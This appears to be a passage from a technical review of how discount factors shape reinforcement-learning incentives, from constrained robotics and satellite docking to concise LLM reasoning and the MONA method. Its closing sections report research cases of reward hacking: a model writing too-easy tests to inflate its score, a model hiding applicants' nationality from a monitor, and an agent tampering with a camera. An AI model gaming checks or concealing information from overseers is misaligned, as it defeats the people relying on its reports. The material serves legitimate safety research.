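On HalfCheetah the agent switches from ignoring the speed limit to obeying it, with little in between. A simple calculation explains why. Suppose running too fast earns k times as much per step as running within the limit and causes a violation of 1 at every step. The fast policy is worth kα/(1−γα), and the slow one 1/(1−γ). They tie when

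λ = ln(γ + k(1−γ))

For k = 3, roughly the ratio in the table, this is about 0.02, between the first two rows. A designer would have trouble finding a λ that produced a cost of exactly 25.

The CarButton results are harder to explain. Both survival methods had higher costs than unconstrained MPO in the main comparison, and increasing the fixed λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the cost from 0 to 143. The agent earned almost no reward, so its continuation value may have been negative at times, which would have rewarded violations. The experiments don't isolate this effect, and the results varied widely between runs. After 3 million steps with the default settings, AS-SAC's cost fell to 4, but its reward was −1.6.

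### Ending the episode at the first violation

An older and stricter method sets the discount to 0 after any violation. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) ends the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its cost budget and gives it a final reward r_e. The paper proves that the best policy is the same as in the constrained task if r_e is low enough. The final reward must be worse than anything the agent could escape by breaking the rule, so that the agent has no reason to break it to avoid a bad future.

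One test was a maze with lava, in which the agent lost 0.1 at each of up to 32 steps until it reached a goal worth 30. An agent that couldn't find the goal would lose at most 3.2 by wandering, so a final reward below −3.2 for entering the lava is enough to make that worse than wandering.

Early termination also makes learning harder, because the agent never sees what happens after a violation. Sun and colleagues gave the agent a memory of its recent steps to help it generalise to unfamiliar states. This agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one, while TD3, a standard algorithm, succeeded in 2 of 10 on each.

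The method failed on a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, whose title stands for "Constraints as Terminations", found that it earned no reward at all, probably because an untrained robot always violates something. They instead use a termination probability

δ = max pᵢ × min(cᵢ/cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1)

where the maximum runs over all constraints, cᵢ is the current violation of constraint i, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of its largest recent violations, and pᵢ is the highest probability the designer allows. The learning target has the same form as before, with α = 1−δ. For collisions and excessive foot forces, pᵢ was 1. For the other constraints it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

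In simulation, the robot earned more reward than one trained with N-P3O, a method that adds penalties to the learning objective, and it exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for N-P3O. On a real obstacle course, it succeeded in 79% of attempts. However, it often would not climb stairs sideways. When the researchers also made following speed commands a constraint, success on those stairs rose from 43% to 85%, and torque violations there rose from 0.3% to 1.8%.

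Because cᵢᵐᵃˣ depends on the agent's recent violations, the task changes as the agent improves. If pᵢ is 0.25 and the robot exceeds a limit by 0.1, the rewards end with probability 0.025 when recent violations reached 1, but with probability 0.25 when they reached only 0.1.

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are non-negative. They don't consider this restrictive, because a designer can add a constant to any reward that has a lower bound. A large enough constant removes the incentive to violate the constraints but, like any survival bonus, it can also make the agent too cautious.

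### Too much caution near the goal

Developers have since applied the scheme to robots that walk and handle objects, for example in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) and *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that, because the scheme takes the maximum over constraints, several violations at once are penalized no more than the worst of them alone. Milosevic and colleagues add the violations together, so each one adds to the penalty.

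In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained a small satellite to dock with a speed limit of 0.05 metres per second in the last half metre. The original scheme had a more serious problem on this task. The satellite entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. It learned to hover just outside the corridor, where it earned nearly as much reward without risking a violation.

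If hovering earns R per step and being at the goal earns r_G but ends the rewards with probability δ at each step, the two are worth

R/(1−γ) and (1−δ)r_G/(1−γ(1−δ))

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.3 these are 100R and about 2.3r_G, so the reward per step at the goal has to be about 44 times the reward for hovering. A slow enough approach would avoid the violation, but until the agent learns one, every attempt to dock looks worse than staying outside.

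To fix this, Arora and colleagues train a second value estimate, which violations don't reduce, to predict how long the satellite will stay correctly docked. The agent learns from both estimates. With this change, it completed 79.4% of docking tasks, and its compliance with the constraints fell only from 0.971 to 0.945.

Their claim that no immediate reward can justify a violation under the original scheme is true only when δ is 1. With δ = 0.25 and a continuation value of 100, an immediate reward above 33 is enough to justify one.

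Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a different weakness when they trained a spacecraft to catch tumbling debris. The scheme scales each constraint by its largest violation anywhere in the task. If an alignment error can reach a metre during the approach, a one-centimetre error during the grasp, when precision matters most, hardly affects the discount. They split each such constraint into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies on contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, and the version with single constraints failed as they had predicted.

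### When a person stops the agent

In all these methods the designer invents the chance of termination. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study a real one, such as a passenger who may stop a self-driving car after too much uncomfortable driving. Each action has a hidden cost, and the passenger ends the trip at each step with probability

1/(1 + e^(b−C))

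where C is the total cost so far and b sets the passenger's tolerance. After the trip ends, the agent receives 0.

For b = 5, the chance of being stopped is 0.7% at a total cost of 0, 12% at 3 and 50% at 5. A mistake with a cost of 2 therefore raises the chance by about 4 percentage points for a driver whose total is 0 and by 38 for one whose total is already 3. A discount that depends only on the original state and action can't represent this difference, so the agent adds its estimate of C to the state and uses the estimated chance of continuing as its discount. It learns the hidden costs from when passengers intervene and when they don't.

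This was tested in two versions of a driving game. In one, the simulated passenger disliked it when the car collected coins. In the other, a model trained on 512 interruptions by five people decided when to stop the car. The table shows average rewards.

| Method | Coins | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore interruptions | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Fixed penalty when stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Learned costs, no varying discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |
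| Learned costs and varying discount | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| The same, plus a penalty for estimated cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The varying discount helped in both versions. An extra penalty at each step helped with the human model but hurt in the coin version, and results on four simple arcade games were similarly mixed.

Tennenholtz and colleagues stress that avoiding interruption and earning reward are the same goal, because the car can earn more on a longer trip. This relies on their assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the car lost a point for every minute of the trip, it would do better by driving badly enough for the passenger to stop it.

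## Discounts in language-model training: shorter reasoning and short-sighted optimisation

Developers usually set γ = 1 when they train language models to reason, as Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each answer is again an episode whose steps are tokens, with a final reward of 1 if the verifier accepts the result and 0 otherwise. Every correct answer then has a return of 1, however long it is, and the model's expected return is its accuracy. Long answers take more computing time, which this objective doesn't include. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* accounts for it by adding a discount.

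### How much accuracy a shorter answer is worth

Suppose a model can answer a set of questions in two styles. The long style takes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, and the short style takes 1,000 tokens and is right 85% of the time. With a discount of γ on every token, the two styles are worth about 0.90γ²⁰⁰⁰ and 0.85γ¹⁰⁰⁰. The short style ranks higher when γ¹⁰⁰⁰ < 0.85/0.90, or when γ is below about 0.99994.

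| γ | Long style | Short style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
| 0.9999 | 0.737 | 0.769 |
| 0.999 | 0.122 | 0.313 |

The effective horizon at the threshold is about 17,500 tokens, almost nine times the length of the long answer. A default discount factor like 0.99 would be far too low here, because it would make 33% accuracy at 900 tokens about as good as 90% accuracy at 1,000 tokens.

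The paper's theory describes what happens as γ approaches 1. If p is the model's accuracy and L is the average length of its correct answers, its value is approximately

p − (1−γ)p(L−1)

with an error of at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the cap on length. When γ is close enough to 1, the first term decides the ranking unless two policies tie on accuracy. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

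The paper concludes that, up to a point, there is no trade-off between accuracy and length. This is only useful if the model uses more tokens than it needs. In the example above, the two styles are not equally accurate, so the Blackwell-optimal choice is still to write 2,000 tokens. The paper also describes the theorem as minimising the mean length of all responses, but L covers only the correct ones. Two models with equal accuracy and equally long correct answers therefore have the same value, even if one spends 500 tokens on each wrong answer and the other 5,000.

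Another theorem bounds how close to 1 the discount factor γ has to be. The bound depends on the number of states, which for a language model is the number of possible token sequences, so it does not help in choosing γ. The researchers instead lower γ until training accuracy starts to fall.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, object that a single discount puts the same pressure on easy and hard questions. The discount per token is the same, but whether a longer answer ranks higher also depends on the proportional gain in accuracy. If 1,000 extra tokens raise accuracy on a hard question from 10% to 15%, the longer answer ranks higher whenever γ is above about 0.9996. At γ = 0.9999, the best policy would give short answers to the questions in the table and a longer answer to the hard one.

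### Token savings in the experiments

The researchers discount only the reward for correctness, and only for reasoning tokens. With K reasoning tokens, an answer receives

γᴷ × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) + a reward for formatting

Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes dropped tags that the verifier needed, or left zeros off the end of a long number.

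The experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A penalty for moving too far from a recent version of the model kept it from learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. The number of answers per question was adjusted where shorter answers would have given the discounted model less training data.

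| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
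| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter. Qwen2.5 14B's answers became 14% to 22% shorter on the same four test sets used for Phi-4. The first four rows are the most reliable because they are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 is equivalent to fewer than two of the 30 problems.

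The equal accuracy is partly a result of how the researchers chose γ. For each model and dataset, they tried several discounts, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest answers. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened its answers but could make them less accurate. These models already write fairly short answers, so the savings may differ for models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

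### Charging for each token instead

A developer could instead subtract a small penalty c for every token. The long style is then worth 0.90 − 2,000c and the short one 0.85 − 1,000c, so the short style ranks higher when c is above 0.00005. That threshold is close to the value of 1−γ at the discount threshold, and the paper treats a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting.

A per-token penalty c and a discount factor γ have different effects on questions the model usually gets wrong, because the penalty applies to wrong answers too. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in 1,000 tokens. With c = 0.0001, the expected return from trying is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the model does better to give up at once, which returns 0. With γ = 0.9999, the expected return from trying is 0.05 × 0.905 = 0.045, so the model does better to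 try.

Some direct methods also apply the pressure to shorten only to correct answers. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the simplest one ranks the answers sampled for each question so that shorter correct ones score higher. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared giving a length reward only to correct answers with giving it to all answers. Including the wrong ones lowered accuracy and made outputs longer. The paper's explanation is that a short wrong answer and a long correct one then receive similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers.

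It isn't clear that discounting works better than cutting answers off at a length limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use such a limit in *DLER*, and report outputs more than 70% shorter with better accuracy than earlier methods. They attribute the accuracy lost in earlier work to poor optimisation rather than to the simplicity of the penalty. The discounting experiments compare discounting only with undiscounted training, so they don't show which method is better.

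### If wrong answers score −1

Many developers score wrong answers −1 instead of 0, and *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) gives this as its example of a reward for mathematics. Without a discount, the choice doesn't affect how policies rank, because the expected return is 2p − 1 instead of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. If the whole reward is discounted, a wrong answer of K tokens is worth −γᴷ, so the model gains by making wrong answers longer. At γ = 0.9999, the penalty is 0.90 after 1,000 tokens but only 0.37 after 10,000.

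Discounting creates an incentive to postpone a penalty, even if the model has no internal signal that its answer is wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and both are equally long. The expected value is then (2p−1)γᴷ, where p is the probability of being correct, γ is the discount factor and K is the answer's length. When p is below 50%, this value is negative, so padding the answer raises it towards zero.

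The discounting paper avoids this because its verifier gives wrong answers a reward of 0, which discounting doesn't change, whatever the answer's length. It also leaves the formatting reward undiscounted, so the model can't reduce a formatting penalty by writing more. The paper notes that the widely used training library VERL discounts both kinds of reward, so a developer who used its discount with negative rewards would bring the incentive back.

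*SHAPE* (2026) guards against the opposite failure, in which a model learns to give short wrong answers because they are discounted less. It reduces the discount factor for each segment of reasoning from 1 to a fixed minimum as the segment gets longer, and proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones, whatever their length.

A learning algorithm can favour longer wrong answers even when γ = 1. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four problems that it always failed, receiving a final reward of −0.5 each time. As its answers grew longer, PPO's loss (the quantity that training minimises) fell. PPO passes the final reward back through the answer, typically multiplying it by 0.95 for each token, and then averages over all tokens. Ignoring the critic's predictions, the total passed back is about 20 × −0.5 = −10. The average is therefore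 −0.01 per token in an answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 in one of 10,000.

GRPO can have a similar bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer among its tokens, so each token in a long answer receives less of it. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the same division favours short answers among the correct ones. The two biases roughly balance in GRPO, according to that paper, so the overall effect is small, but it is larger in the related algorithm GSPO. Scoring wrong answers 0 doesn't remove the bias towards long wrong answers, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which makes the 0 negative whenever another answer in the group is correct.

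### When the size of the discount stops mattering

GRPO also divides each score by the group's standard deviation, and Kassenaar and colleagues point out that this can magnify tiny differences in length. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 1,100. At γ = 0.9999 their rewards are 0.905 and 0.896. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, these become +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had been right and four wrong. A discount much closer to 1 would give practically the same numbers, so in groups like this γ no longer controls how strongly training favours brevity.

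Kassenaar and colleagues therefore leave out the division. They also let the model choose one of three modes at the start of each answer, and give each mode its own reward for a correct answer:

- NoThink starts at 1.3 and has the steepest discount
- Short starts at 1.2 and has a milder discount
- Long always gets 1

Wrong answers get a reward of 0. A correct answer gets the highest reward in NoThink mode if it is below about 800 tokens, in Short mode if it is between 800 and 3,000, and in Long mode if it is longer. A correct NoThink answer of 256 tokens gets 1.25, so NoThink is the better choice if it is at least 80% as accurate as Long.

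The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with three random seeds. On MATH500, a test of competition problems, its answers shrank from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On the easier GSM8K, it used 76% fewer tokens.

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) varies the discount within an answer, making it steeper where the model is uncertain about the next token. The discount scales each token's training signal but does not change the answer's reward, so it is a learning aid rather than a penalty on length.

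### A discount of 0 and an overseer's judgement

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount for a different purpose. The aim is to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. For example, an agent might do something at one step that makes a later check easier to pass, and an overseer who looks at each step may see nothing wrong.

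Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on

r(s,a) + A(s,a)

where r is the immediate reward and A, the approval, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Nothing that happens at later steps affects how the agent learns to act at this one, which is equivalent to a discount of 0.

Suppose an honest first step earns 0.5 and leads to a later reward of 0.6, while a step that weakens the later check earns 0.3 and leads to a later reward of 1. With no discounting (γ = 1), the totals are 1.1 and 1.3, so weakening the check ranks higher. The honest step ranks higher when γ is below 0.5. But if weakening the check led to a reward of 10, γ would have to be below about 0.02. Only γ = 0 removes the incentive however large the later reward is.

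The discount for shorter reasoning is close to 1 and applies to every token. It penalises length, but the developer still wants the model to work towards the final result. MONA's discount applies between steps, and a step can be a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens, so it doesn't encourage shorter responses. The designer still accounts for later outcomes through the approval, which requires a person or another model to judge those outcomes in advance.

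Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas a normally trained agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, or by any other trick that fits within one step. The theorem also covers only incentives, and a model may have learned bad behaviour before MONA training began.

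### What the agent can no longer learn

MONA preserves the original task's optimal policy if approval is perfect, meaning that A is the value of acting optimally from the next state on. In that case, r + A is the reward of Pitis's optimizing MDP with γ = 0. However, providing such approval requires somebody to know much of the solution already.

A real overseer knows less, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value of carrying on as an expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the original reward. However, the agent won't learn a plan whose merit the overseer can't see. They cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty finding it, because no overseer would have approved it. In early 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of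 the time, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

### Three tests

Two of the three tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. The agents received the same rewards with and without MONA. The only difference was whether the second step's reward could influence training on the first step.

In the programming test, the model wrote test cases for a problem and then a program whose score depended on those test cases. Another model checked that the test cases were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but far too easy test cases, and by about 500 training steps it was exploiting them heavily. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs were better. This held across ten random seeds.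 The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the loan test, the model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the "right" decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached about that level. Ordinary training exceeded it because the model learned to convey nationality in a form that the monitor didn't detect. Changing only the stated nationality sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but not MONA's. In this test, the extra reward that MONA missed came from using nationality, which the designer didn't want the model to do.

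The last test was a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can collect the reward twice by interfering with a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original data. Under ordinary PPO, the agent interfered in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it interfered in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. MONA also corrected an agent that began training with a policy of always interfering, which is good evidence that the method changes the incentive and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick.

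In the grid, an agent with a discount of 0 and no approval receives only a penalty of 0.01 for each step towards the box, so it has no reason to move unless it starts next to the reward. Without approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

As an intermediate option, the designer can let the agent optimise over a fixed number of steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that rewards beyond this limit have no weight, whereas any positive discount factor gives them some. In the grid, longer horizons made interference more common, and tricks that needed more steps appeared only at longer horizons. But a designer who doesn't know what trick to expect can't calculate a safe limit. A longer horizon can also lower the total reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

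### Where the approval comes from

Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the summary's approval. The discount was still 0, but the unwanted behaviour returned because the approval now included the later reward that the discount was supposed to exclude. If the overseer plays out the whole episode and approves whatever scored well, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

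In the original grid, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath replaced that policy with classifiers trained to predict intended and unwanted behaviour. The best agent trained with these classifiers never interfered with the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to misbehave. Heath says longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the interference.
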